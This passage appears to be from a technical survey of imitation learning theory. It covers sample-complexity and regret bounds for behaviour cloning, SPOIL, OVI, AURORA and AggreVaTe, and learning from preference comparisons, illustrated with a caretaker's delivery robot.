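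Their clone is the policy in Π with the smallest log loss. Each demonstrated step adds log(1/p) to the loss, where p is the probability the policy gives the expert's action. An action with p = 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. A trajectory's probability is the product of these action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss selects the policy in Π under which the demonstrated trajectories are most likely. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss, often before a second stage in which people compare the models' answers.

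Each policy defines a probability distribution over trajectories, and the next step is to measure how far the clone's distribution P is from the expert's distribution P^E. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √P^E(τ))²,

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. A standard result on maximum likelihood guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

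D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon does not appear here, because a demonstration counts as one draw from the distribution over trajectories, whatever its length.

It remains to turn this distance into a value gap. Let ρ be the probability that the clone and a deterministic expert disagree at least once during an episode. It makes no difference which of them is driving, because until the first disagreement they take the same actions and pass through the same states with the same probabilities. This symmetry removes the problem of unfamiliar states. An episode without any disagreement costs nothing and an episode with one costs at most R, so the gap is at most Rρ. Foster and colleagues also prove that ρ is at most 4D². Their final bound is

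value gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

If every policy in Π is deterministic, this result has a shorter derivation. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share ρ of all episodes fits n demonstrations perfectly with probability (1−ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). By a union bound over the |Π| policies, the probability that any policy with ρ above log(|Π|/δ)/n fits all n demonstrations is at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, any clone that fits them all has a gap of at most R · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

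The older analysis bounded the error rate per step by roughly log(|Π|/δ)/n and then multiplied by HR. For a small class Π, this combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The clone can have an error rate of 1/n per step if one episode in n takes place in a building that the demonstrations never covered and the clone is wrong at every step there. But it then fails in only one episode in n, which lowers its average return by R/n. The loss would reach HR/n only if the same number of errors were spread thinly over many episodes, and the clone would then have disagreed with the demonstrations.

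### What horizon-independence requires

For H to drop out of the bound, the total reward must stay bounded as episodes get longer, and the complexity log|Π| must not grow with H. Stationary policies meet the second condition because they apply the same rule at every step. Neural networks that use the same weights at every step usually meet it too. In the table, L is the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for a single step. The table omits constants and δ.

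| Policy class | Total reward at most R | Up to 1 per step (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | R·L/n | H·L/n |
| A separate rule for each step | H·R·L/n | H²·L/n |

For deterministic policies with 20 states and 4 actions, L is 20·log 4, or about 28. With one rule for all steps and δ = 0.05, the bound including its constants is 251·R/n. About 25,000 demonstrations therefore guarantee a gap of at most 1% of R, whether the episode has 50 steps or 5,000. With a separate rule for each of 1,000 steps, the same guarantee requires about 22 million demonstrations.

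When R = H and the same rule applies at every step, the gap grows only linearly in H. Researchers had previously achieved this for general policy classes only with interactive experts. Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in general. Even with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, every algorithm, including those that may query the expert, has an expected gap of order H/n on some task. The uncovered building shows why this is plausible. If it comes up once in n episodes, n episodes of any kind of training may easily miss it, and the robot then loses 1 there on each of H steps.

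Interaction still helps when each step has its own rule. A log-loss version of DAgger then has a gap of order μ·log(|Π|H/δ)/n, where μ, the value lost to one mistake, replaces the total reward R. Interaction may also help when Π does not contain the expert's policy, a case the main theorems leave out. If the best policy in Π errs at a rate ε₀ per step, ordinary cloning can have a gap of order RHε₀ that more data will not reduce. The gap is again independent of the horizon only if some policy in Π is close to the expert over whole trajectories, which is a much stricter condition.

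Foster and colleagues trained clones on four tasks and scaled the rewards so that the expert always earned about 1. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap did not grow significantly with H. In a task where the program had to close open brackets in the right order, the gap did grow. This agrees with the theory, because longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert, but it also shows that log|Π| can itself depend on the horizon.

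### Experts who act at random

If the expert chooses at random, a single disagreement no longer shows that the clone is wrong. A caretaker who takes the ramp in 60% of cases disagrees even with a perfect copy of himself about half the time. ρ is then useless, and Foster and colleagues return to the performance difference lemma. Let Δ be the sum of V^E − Q^E along a trajectory. When the learner is driving, the expectation of Δ is the value gap. When the expert is driving, the expectation is 0, and the expectation of Δ² is

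σ² = Σ E_expert[(V^E_h(s_h) − Q^E_h(s_h, a_h))²].

This is the variance in value that the expert's random choices cause. A general inequality limits how much an expectation can change between two distributions in terms of the Hellinger distance and the typical size of Δ. The remaining difficulty is that Δ could be very large when the learner is driving. Foster and colleagues cut it off at a size of order R and show that this loses almost nothing. They obtain, up to constants,

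value gap ≤ √(σ² · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · log n · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

If σ² is 0, as it is for a deterministic expert, the gap shrinks like 1/n, apart from the factor log n. Otherwise it shrinks like 1/√n, so making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. σ² depends on how much the expert's randomness affects the value, so it is also 0 for a caretaker who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes.

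Since σ² is at most R², this bound is also horizon-independent when R and log|Π| are. But if the robot can earn 1 on every step, σ may be as large as H, and then the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap grows like H². Foster and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this growth, even one that can query the expert. If no single action changes the expert's expected total by more than a constant, the number grows only linearly in H.

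### Endless tasks without a model of the expert

These arguments do not carry over directly to infinite-horizon tasks. A clone that errs at a constant rate will eventually disagree with the expert, so ρ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The assumption that Π contains the expert's policy is also doubtful when the expert is a person. Moulin and colleagues point out that people act inconsistently and react to things missing from the recorded state.

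Their algorithm SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning) instead relies on an assumption about the task. Every state-action pair has d known features, such as the robot's charge or its distance from the lift, and every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The reward is discounted, the learner's only data are recorded state-action pairs, and the expert may follow any policy.

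SPOIL uses the version of the lemma with the expert's states. The gap is the average, over those states, of Q^L at the expert's action minus Q^L at the learner's action, times 1/(1−γ). Since Q^L is unknown, in each round a critic looks for the candidate Q-function under which the expert's recorded actions have the largest lead over the learner's. An actor then multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The true Q^L is among the critic's candidates, so if the largest lead is small, the true gap is small as well. After K rounds, SPOIL returns one of its K policies at random.

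Write g for the value gap one is willing to accept. Moulin and colleagues prove that SPOIL reaches an expected gap of order g with about

d/((1−γ)⁴g²)

expert samples, up to logarithms. The number of rounds is of order log(number of actions)/((1−γ)⁴g²). Neither formula contains any measure of how complicated the expert is. The dependence on the effective horizon is steep, however. With d = 7, γ = 0.99 and g = 1, which is 1% of the maximum value, the formula gives 700 million samples. An older method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) needs d/((1−γ)²g²), or 70,000, but it assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and that the reward is linear in the features. If the Q-functions belong to a general class instead of being linear, the bound for SPOIL grows to 1/((1−γ)⁸g⁴) times a complexity term. In the same example, that is more than 10¹⁶, so it establishes that learning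 is possible but is no guide to how much data to collect.

In practice SPOIL needs much less. Moulin and colleagues tested it on a random task with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features. One expert was a simple policy with 7 parameters, and the other was a neural network trained to behave like it. SPOIL did well with both, while cloning did much worse with the network, even though cloning's policy class contained that expert. Moulin and colleagues concede that cloning is likely to be the better choice when a simple policy works in a complicated environment.

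### Demonstrations without actions

Sometimes the demonstrations do not show the expert's actions. For example, a camera in the corridor records where the caretaker's robot went, but not which buttons the caretaker pressed. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, study this problem, which they call "imitation learning from features alone". The learner receives the features on which the reward depends, for state-action pairs drawn from the expert's discounted occupancy measure. It may also act in the environment, in episodes that end after each step with probability 1−γ. In their formulas, H is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), not an episode length, and is written out here. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features, which is stricter than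 the assumption behind SPOIL.

The algorithm trains two learners with opposing goals. The first adjusts the weights of an estimated reward so that the expert scores well and the current policy scores badly. The second learns a policy under these changing rewards, with bonuses for trying poorly explored actions. To come within g of the expert's value, the algorithm needs about W²/((1−γ)²g²) expert samples, where W limits the size of the reward weights, and about d³·log(number of actions)/((1−γ)^(9/2)·g²) episodes of its own.

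Moulin and colleagues also prove two lower bounds, both using tasks with one good state and one bad state. In the first, the learner has unlimited expert data, so it knows exactly how often the expert is in the good state. It doesn't know which action leads there, and finding out by experiment takes on the order of d/((1−γ)²g²) interactions. Learning from recordings alone is therefore impossible here, although it is possible when the recordings include actions. In the second, the learner can interact without limit, but the expert is in the good state only slightly more than half the time. Identifying the good state is like detecting a slightly biased coin, and it takes on the order of W²/((1−γ)²g²) expert samples, even if the expert is deterministic. With visible actions, the number of samples needed for a deterministic expert grows only like 1/g.

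The bound on expert samples is thus optimal up to logarithms, but the bound on interactions may be far from optimal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for d = 7, γ = 0.99 and g = 1, the lower bound on interactions is of order 70,000 and the upper bound is of order 3 × 10¹¹.

### When only the expert's values are modelled

SPOIL must be able to represent the Q-function of every policy it tries. Representing only the expert's Q-function would be easier. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is enough if the learner can query the expert while acting, but not otherwise.

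The reason lies in the two versions of the lemma. The version that contains only the expert's value functions also contains the learner's states, and a learner with nothing but recordings has no labels there. The algorithm OVI (on-policy value-based imitation) visits those states and asks the expert for its action in each. It learns one step of the episode at a time, because the states at step h depend only on the policies for the steps before it. At each step it runs the same contest between critic and actor as SPOIL. In an episodic task with total reward at most R, it reaches a gap of g with about

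H⁵R⁴ · log(number of actions) · log(number of candidate Q-functions)/g⁴

expert queries. For H = 10, R = 1 and g = 0.1, the factor H⁵R⁴/g⁴ alone is a billion. A variant reduces the corresponding factor for expert queries to H³R²/g², or 100,000, but still needs as many episodes as before. Both variants produce a separate rule for each step, so neither gives a policy for an endless task.

Without interaction, the problem is hard even for H = 2. Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks with deterministic rewards and transitions, in which the learner knows that the expert's Q-function is one of only two candidates. Any method that relies on recorded trajectories still needs on the order of X/g trajectories, where X is proportional to the number of states. In effect, it has to learn the right action separately for each state, as if it had no model.

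They prove a stronger result for methods that derive their policy from estimated values. In a task with three states, such a method can have a gap of at least ¼ however many demonstrations it receives. In one example, a robot can go left or right from the start, and both lead to a total reward of 1 under the expert's policy. The expert always goes left. On the right, one of two buttons earns the reward and the other earns nothing, but the demonstrations never show which. A policy based on values treats left and right alike, so it goes right half the time, where it may press the wrong button half the time. A plain clone avoids this problem here because it copies the expert and goes left. A learner that can interact with the expert can go right once and ask which button to press.

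Whether interaction helps therefore depends on what the learner can represent. If its policy class contains the expert's policy and is not too large, recorded demonstrations are enough. If it can represent only the expert's value function, it needs interaction unless the demonstrations cover the states that matter. If it can represent only the reward function, interaction does not help in general, because the learner can know a state's reward without knowing how to reach that state.

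Viano and colleagues compared the methods in four standard control tasks. The expert was a neural network with 64 neurons per layer, and the learners had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the learners shrank. OVI did best at every size. These experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one rule for all steps, and the theorem does not apply to this version.

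Foster and colleagues had already found a related advantage in two-step tasks where the expert also reveals how much worse every other action would be. A learner that chooses its own states can then avoid copying a complicated policy. An expert who can only say which of two actions is better provides part of this information.

### Continuous actions

All the bounds for cloning above depend on how often the learner picks exactly the expert's action. This makes sense for a choice between the lift and the ramp but not for a steering angle, which a learner will practically never match exactly. For deterministic policies with continuous actions, ρ is then 1 and the Hellinger distance stays at its maximum, however close the angles are.

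Small errors in the angle can cause large errors in the path. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this can happen even under very favourable conditions. They consider deterministic systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its action changes gradually with the state. They prove that in some such problems, every smooth, deterministic learner has an error when it controls the system that is exponentially larger in H than the error achievable in the expert's states from the same data. Adding a fixed kind of random noise to the learner's actions does not help.

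The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor imitation. If the learner copies either expert, it may be in the other expert's system, where its corrections amplify every small deviation. If a deviation grows by 10% per step, a millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

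This result describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues found no growth with H in their walking task, which had continuous actions too. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe several ways to avoid the exponential growth. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Policies that commit to several actions at once or randomise in more complex ways, as many current robot systems do, can also work. In a simulation of the difficult system, a policy that randomised in a more complex way had much smaller errors than plain cloning, and executing its actions in blocks of four or eight reduced them further. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth.

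## Approaching an expert's value from comparisons of actions

By the performance difference lemma, the gap between the expert's value and the learner's is the sum of V^E − Q^E over the states the learner visits. A comparison of two actions gives evidence about which has the higher Q^E. If the robot is in the lobby and the caretaker prefers the ramp to the lift, Q^E is probably higher for the ramp. Sekhari and colleagues used this idea to design an algorithm, and they bounded both its regret and the number of questions the expert has to answer.

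Since the expert judges actions by its own future reward, the preference score of action a over action b at step h is

f*_h(s, a, b) = Q^E_h(s, a) − Q^E_h(s, b),

and the expert prefers a with probability φ(f*_h(s, a, b)), where φ is the link function. Sekhari and colleagues solve the problem for a single decision and then run one copy of the solution for each step of the episode.

### A single decision

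When an episode has only one step, the problem is a contextual dueling bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a state, picks two of the A available actions and decides whether to ask the expert which is better. Its regret is the total amount by which the two actions fall short of the best one.

The algorithm for this problem, AURORA, starts with a class F of possible score functions that contains the true one, f*. Every function in F must be antisymmetric, so swapping the two actions only changes the sign of the score. It must also be transitive, so if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. These conditions ensure each function has a best action in every state.

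AURORA uses a regression oracle, a program that predicts the score of each pair before the expert answers and updates its predictions afterwards. Sekhari and colleagues assume that the oracle's total loss exceeds that of the best function in F by at most Υ. If F is finite, Υ is about log|F|, and for functions linear in d features it is about d·log T.

An oracle that predicts the answers well also predicts the scores well, unless the link function is so flat that different scores produce nearly the same answers. Let α be the smallest slope of the link function for scores between −1 and 1, which is about 0.197 for the logistic link. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared differences between the predicted and true scores, added up over all queries, are at most

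β = 4Υ/α + (16 + 24α)/α² · log(4·log T/δ).

AURORA therefore keeps every function in F whose squared differences from the predictions add up to at most β. The true function f* is among them. Each of these plausible functions has a best action in the current state, and together these actions form the set of candidates. If there is only one candidate, it must be the best action, so the learner takes it without asking the expert. This happens, for example, when the ramp is the best action under every plausible function, even if the functions differ on how much better it is. If there are several candidates, the learner draws two actions at random and asks the expert to compare them.

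AURORA switches once between two ways of drawing the actions. In each round, it measures the width of the disagreement, which is the largest difference between two plausible functions on any pair of candidates. No candidate's regret can exceed this width. If a candidate a is not the best action a*, some plausible function rates a at least as highly as a*, so the true lead of a* over a is at most the difference between that function and f* on this pair. While the widths of all queries so far add up to less than √(AT/β), the regret from exploring is still acceptable, and AURORA draws both actions uniformly from the candidates.

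After that, it favours actions with high predicted scores. If the scores are differences between estimated rewards r, each action other than the predicted best has probability

p(a) = 1/(A + γ′·(r(best) − r(a))), with γ′ = √(AT/β),

and the predicted best gets the rest. With A = 4 and γ′ = 100, an action that trails by 0.1 has a probability of about 7%, and one that trails by 0.5 has about 2%. This rule limits the expected regret in a round to about γ′ times the squared prediction error plus A/γ′. Over T rounds the errors add up to at most β, so the total is about γ′β + AT/γ′, or 2√(ATβ).

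### How much AURORA loses and how often it asks

The bound √(ATβ) holds for every problem of this kind, but a better bound holds if the best action leads every other action by at least a fixed number Δ in every state. (In the previous section, Δ was a sum along a trajectory.) If a wrong action is still a candidate, some plausible function disagrees with f* by at least Δ. Such disagreements cannot last long, because each query about a disputed pair rules out some functions.

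The eluder dimension, written dim below, limits how many queries this takes. It is the length of the longest sequence of questions in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. For linear functions it is roughly the number of features. Sekhari and colleagues obtain, up to logarithms,

regret ≤ min{√(ATβ), A²β²·dim/Δ}

queries ≤ min{T, A³β³·dim²/Δ²}.

If Δ is 0.1, then 1/Δ² is only 100, so the number of queries hardly depends on how long the learner runs. But if a robot has two equally good routes, Δ is 0, and AURORA may keep querying the expert about them forever, although the answer doesn't affect the value. Sekhari and colleagues give a version of the one-step bound for problems where the lead is small only occasionally. If the lead is at most ε in T_ε of the rounds, the regret is at most of order T_ε·β + A²β²·dim/ε.

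They also proved that no algorithm can have regret below order √(AT) on every problem, and that any algorithm achieving this rate needs on the order of A/Δ² queries on some problem. Apart from logarithms, the dependence on T and Δ is therefore the best possible, but the dependence on A is not. For linear scores, β and dim both grow roughly like d, so the second regret term is of order A²d³/Δ. Ji, He and Gu reduce this to d²/Δ in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. They apply their algorithm to language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer.

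The constants in AURORA's bounds are very large. The proof gives a regret of at most 68·√(ATβ)·log(4/δ). With the logistic link, four actions, Υ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 4,000, and the bound falls below 2T, the largest possible regret, only after about 370 million rounds. To explain why saving queries matters, Sekhari and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a 2022 language model trained with about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. The theorem shows how regret grows but is not useful for deciding how many answers to collect. The paper includes no experiments and leaves practical implementations to future work.

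### One copy for each step

For an episode of H steps, the algorithm AURORAE runs H copies of AURORA. At step h, the learner passes the current state to copy h, which returns two actions and decides whether to query the expert. The learner then takes one of the two actions, each with probability ½, and moves on to step h + 1. It does this without observing rewards or needing the expert to take actions in the environment.

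With regret measured against the expert, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to logarithms,

regret ≤ H · min{√(ATβ), A²β²·dim/Δ} − Adv

queries ≤ H · min{T, A³β³·dim²/Δ²}.

A is again the number of actions. β bounds the prediction errors of each copy and now contains log(H·log T/δ), because the bounds must hold for all H copies at once. dim is the eluder dimension of the class of score functions for a single step. Δ is the smallest gap in Q^E between the best action and any other, across all states and steps. The last term, Adv, is never negative and measures how much the learner can outperform the expert.

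The factor H and the term Adv both come from the performance difference lemma. Adding and subtracting the highest Q^E-value at every step gives

value gap = Σ E_learner[max_a Q^E_h(s_h, a) − Q^E_h(s_h, a_h)] − Σ E_learner[max_a Q^E_h(s_h, a) − V^E_h(s_h)].

Each term of the first sum is the regret of one copy of AURORA in one episode. Each of the H copies satisfies the one-step bound, so the total is at most H times that bound. The second sum, added up over all episodes, is Adv. It cannot be negative, because V^E is an average of Q^E-values and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

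The states that reach copy h depend on the other copies, which are still learning. The one-step bound still applies, because it holds for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary. The copies don't share what they learn, so if the same choice between ramp and lift comes up at 50 different steps, the caretaker has to teach it 50 times. The lower bounds cover only a single decision, so they do not show that the factor H is necessary.

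### The scale of the scores

Sekhari and colleagues assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that every preference score lies between −1 and 1. These assumptions can conflict, because a score is the difference between two total rewards over the rest of the episode and can be as large as H. For example, if one door leads to a reward of 1 on each of 50 steps and the other leads to no reward, the score is about 50. They do not say how to reconcile the two ranges, and the meaning of the bound depends on how one does so.

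There is no conflict, and the theorem holds as stated, if the total reward of an episode is at most 1. The same is true if rewards can be as high as 1 per step but no single action changes the expert's expected total by more than 1. The corridor task in the previous section is an example of this second case, since the expert can correct a wrong turn in one step.

Otherwise the scores have to be divided by H. If the expert's answers also depend on the divided scores, the theorem bounds the regret in units of H, and converting back to the original units multiplies the bound by H. The worst-case bound becomes H²·√(ATβ). The lead Δ shrinks to Δ/H on the new scale. The second regret term therefore becomes H³A²β²·dim/Δ, with the eluder dimension measured at the finer scale Δ/H, and the factor H in the corresponding query bound becomes H³.

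The bound is much worse if the expert follows the logistic link with the original scores. When the difference is as large as 10, the expert almost never errs, so the answers give very little information about how large the difference is. The link's smallest slope α, measured on the divided scores, is then about H·e^(−H), and β contains 1/α². For H = 10, β is more than 100,000 times as large as before.

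| Rewards and scores | Worst-case regret | Episodes for an average gap of 1% of the highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Episode total at most 1 | H·√(ATβ) | 10⁴·H²·Aβ |
| Up to 1 per step, one action changes the total by at most 1 | H·√(ATβ) | 10⁴·Aβ |
| Up to 1 per step, expert judges the difference divided by H | H²·√(ATβ) | 10⁴·H²·Aβ |
| Up to 1 per step, expert judges the full difference (logistic) | H²·√(ATβ) | 10⁴·H²·Aβ, with β of order e^(2H)/H² |

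The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The exponential growth in the last row may be an artefact of the proof, which requires estimating the size of every score. To choose an action, the learner only needs to know which one is better, and this is easier to find out when the difference is large.

### Doing better than the expert

Suppose the robot can drive slowly or at normal speed at each of 50 steps. Driving slowly earns 0.5 and driving at normal speed earns 0.6, and both lead to the same next state. The caretaker always drives slowly, so he earns 25 in total. A learner that copies him perfectly also earns 25, with or without DAgger's corrections.

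If the learner instead asks him which action leads to the better future, the score is 0.1, and with the logistic link he picks normal speed with probability 0.525. After enough comparisons, the learner drives at normal speed throughout and earns 30. The Adv term is 50 × 0.1 = 5 per episode.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues work out the general case in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, the conference version of the same paper. If some action improves on the expert by more than a constant c in every state and at every step, Adv exceeds cHT. The rest of the bound grows only like √T, so the average regret eventually falls to −cH or below.

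The model therefore assumes that the expert is better at judging actions than at driving. This is plausible for a caretaker who is clumsy with the remote control, or who has never tried normal speed but can imagine the result. It is less plausible if he drives slowly because he wrongly believes that slow driving earns more. His answers would then favour slow driving too, and the learner would do no better than if it had copied his driving.

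Sekhari and colleagues call comparisons a somewhat weaker query than DAgger's, but neither can fully replace the other. A learner can't tell from any number of comparisons that the caretaker drives slowly, or from any number of demonstrations that he shouldn't.

### AggreVaTe and measured rewards

An earlier algorithm could already outperform its expert, but it needed more information. Ross and Bagnell (2014) introduced AggreVaTe ("aggregate values to imitate") in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. In each trial, the learner acts until a randomly chosen step and then tries out an action. The expert takes over for the rest of the episode, and the learner records the total cost (negative reward) from the trial action onwards. After each iteration's trials, the learner trains on all the records so far, looking for a policy whose actions lead to low costs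 when the expert takes over afterwards.

Ross and Bagnell illustrate AggreVaTe's advantage over DAgger with a car near a cliff. DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. If the car drives off the cliff at once, the expert in effect "simply chooses to go straight from then on", which is very easy to imitate, so DAgger may learn to drive off the cliff. AggreVaTe, by contrast, records how bad the fall is.

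After K iterations with unlimited data in each, their bound is

value gap ≤ H·(ε_class + ε_online) + O(Q_max·H·log H/K),

where Q_max is the largest possible cost from any step to the end. The error ε_class is the average amount by which the best policy in the learner's class falls short of the best action, judged by the expert's future costs. The error ε_online is the average regret of the method that updates the policy from one iteration to the next. As in AURORAE, the factor H comes from adding up one-step errors.

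Ross and Bagnell bound the gap under limited data when the learner tries actions uniformly at random and predicts their costs by regression. Even if the regression adds no error, the gap shrinks only as one over the fourth root of the number of recorded futures. In AURORAE, the average gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes, although each answer is a single bit. This difference does not mean that bits are more informative than costs, because Ross and Bagnell attribute their slow rate partly to using regression with squared errors and mention other methods that avoid one of the square roots.

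An AggreVaTe expert has to drive for half an episode on average to produce one estimate of Q^E, and the reward has to be measured. An AURORAE expert answers a question without driving, but has to predict how well its own driving would go. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an even more convenient source, an oracle that returns Q^E for any state and action. A simulator can provide these values by running the expert's policy many times, which may take a lot of computing time. The learner can estimate only differences between Q^E-values from comparisons, and it needs many answers for each difference.

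### The limit of relying on the expert's future

A policy can outperform the expert without being the best policy. For example, a robot may turn left or right at each of a task's two steps, and the expert always turns left.

| First turn | Second turn | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.5 |
| Left | Right | 0 |
| Right | Left | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 |

At the first step, the expert compares turning left with turning right, given that it would turn left afterwards in both cases. Turning left first is worth 0.5 and turning right first is worth 0, so with the logistic link the expert prefers left with probability 0.62. The learner therefore learns to turn left twice and earns 0.5, while the best policy earns 1.

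This example satisfies all the assumptions of the theorem. The total reward is at most 1, and the best action leads by at least 0.5 in every state. The regret against the expert is as small as the theorem guarantees, and Adv is close to 0 because the learner seldom visits the one state where it could improve on the expert. When exploration takes the learner to the right, the expert tells it that a second right turn is better. But this does not change the comparison at the first step, which still depends on what the expert would do next.

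The answers would be different if the expert imagined the best possible driver taking over. The first comparison would then be between 0.5 and 1, and the theorem would apply with the best policy in the role of the expert. But the expert would have to know how the best policy would continue, which is difficult if nobody has found that policy yet. SEARN, an older algorithm that Ross and Bagnell discuss, instead evaluates an action by letting the learner's current policy continue after it. Once that policy has learned to turn right at the second step, a right turn at the first step is worth 1. Ross and Bagnell consider this approach impractical for many imitation tasks, and users of SEARN usually let the expert continue instead.

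An expert who is too good can also mislead the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the short road without trouble, so the expert's future costs are lower there. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the short road, AggreVaTe still steers the learner towards it, and the learner eventually falls off. AURORAE avoids this problem only because it assumes that F contains the expert's true score function, which lets the learner find the right action at every point of the narrow road. In both examples, how well the expert does after an action is a poor predictor of what the learner could achieve.

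### Average win rates instead of an expert's value

Comparisons at single states do not have to come from an expert with a policy. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study episodes in which the probability of preferring one action to another can take any value, with no underlying reward or Q-function. The probabilities may also change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the whole sequence is fixed in advance. In their example, a web page shows a user two items at a time. The user's click is the comparison, and the pair shown influences what the user wants to see next.

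Tsuchiya and colleagues have no Q-function to score actions with, so they use the Borda score, the probability that an action wins against an opponent drawn uniformly from all A actions, including itself. The loss at each step is 1 minus the average Borda score of the two actions being compared. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

If S is the number of states, counted separately for each step, and the learner knows the transition probabilities, the best achievable regret is of order

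min{HT, (H³SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)},

up to logarithms. For H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and a million episodes, this is about 740,000, or 0.74 per episode out of a possible 10. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the upper bound grows by a term of order HSA·√T and a smaller one.

The exponent is 2/3 instead of 1/2 because learning Borda scores requires comparisons with bad actions. Suppose a beats b 51% of the time and c 60% of the time, while b always beats c. The Borda scores of a and b are 0.54 and 0.66, so b counts as the best action even though it loses to a slightly more often than it wins. The learner can't discover this by comparing only a with b. It also has to include c in some comparisons, and it incurs a loss each time. In AURORA, by contrast, the learner can find the better of two good actions by comparing just those two.

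A rough calculation for a single state and step gives the exponent. If the learner makes random comparisons in a share q of its T rounds, those rounds contribute up to qT to the regret, and errors in the resulting estimates contribute about √(AT/q). The two terms are equal when q = (A/T)^(1/3), which makes the regret of order A^(1/3)·T^(2/3). In longer episodes, a random comparison can also lead to a bad state. Tsuchiya and colleagues proved that this raises the regret by a factor of H^(1/3) compared with tasks in which the pair shown does not affect the next state.

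Their algorithm chooses an occupancy measure for each episode based on the losses estimated so far. It is restricted to policies that make a uniformly random comparison with a fixed probability in every state. One such comparison gives unbiased estimates of the Borda scores of all actions in that state.

This guarantee does not bound the gap between the learned policy's value and any expert's value, even if an expert with a policy provides all the answers. Within one state, the action with the highest Q^E also has the highest Borda score if the link function is increasing. But the algorithm adds up win rates over the episode, and a high win rate may only mean that the alternatives are poor.

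Suppose the robot picks one of two rooms at the first step, earning nothing, and then works there for 20 steps. In the first room, both available actions earn 0.9, so each has a Borda score of 0.5. In the second, one action earns 0.5 and the other earns 0. The better one beats the other with probability 0.62, so its Borda score is 0.56. An expert who works in the first room earns 18. His comparisons at the first step strongly favour that room, which gives it a lead of about 0.5 in Borda score, but over the next 20 steps the second room gains about 1.2 on the first. The policy with the best total Borda score therefore works in the second room and earns 10, 8 less than the expert.

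## Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories

A labeler who compares two finished delivery rounds judges what happened and does not have to imagine how an expert would have continued. The learner can therefore aim for the best policy instead of the expert's. In the standard model, each of T learning rounds consists of two episodes of H steps. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the labeler prefers the first trajectory with probability φ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where r(τ) is the hidden total reward of trajectory τ. The regret of a round is the best policy's value minus the average value of the two chosen policies. The learner gets one bit of feedback for 2H steps and must infer which steps made the difference.

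### Cycles with a perfect labeler

Xu and colleagues proved that even a labeler who never errs can have preferences between policies that form a cycle, so removing labeling errors does not always make the problem easier. Suppose the robot can take three routes, each with three equally likely total rewards. The first route earns 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9, the second 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8, and the third 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five.

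All three routes average 0.5 here, so the cycle doesn't favor a worse policy. If the first route's best total rises from 0.9 to 1, however, its average rises to 0.53 and every pairing still turns out as before. The first route is then the best policy, but it loses to the third route more often than it wins.

Xu and colleagues therefore assume that if one policy's value from some state exceeds another's by v, the better policy's trajectory from that state wins with probability at least ½ + C₀·v, for some constant C₀ above zero. A linear link function guarantees this, because the average of a linear function depends only on the average difference. The assumption can fail with a logistic link. For example, a route that earns 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing has value 2, but a logistic labeler prefers it to a certain reward of 1 only 34% of the time.

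Under this assumption, the learner can work backwards from the last step without seeing any rewards. The first algorithm of Xu and colleagues needs a simulator that can start the robot in any state. At each state, the algorithm compares actions in pairs. The simulator takes each action and then follows the policy already learned for the later steps, and the labeler compares the two partial trajectories. Because the learner's own policy chooses the later actions, as in SEARN, the algorithm solves the two-turn task of the previous section.

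By the performance difference lemma, an error of ε/H at every state adds up to a value gap of at most ε. Finding the best of A actions to within ε/H takes on the order of AH²/ε² comparisons, provided that preferences also grow stronger as values move apart. With S states, counted separately for each step, the total is

H²SA/ε² comparisons and H³SA/ε² simulator steps,

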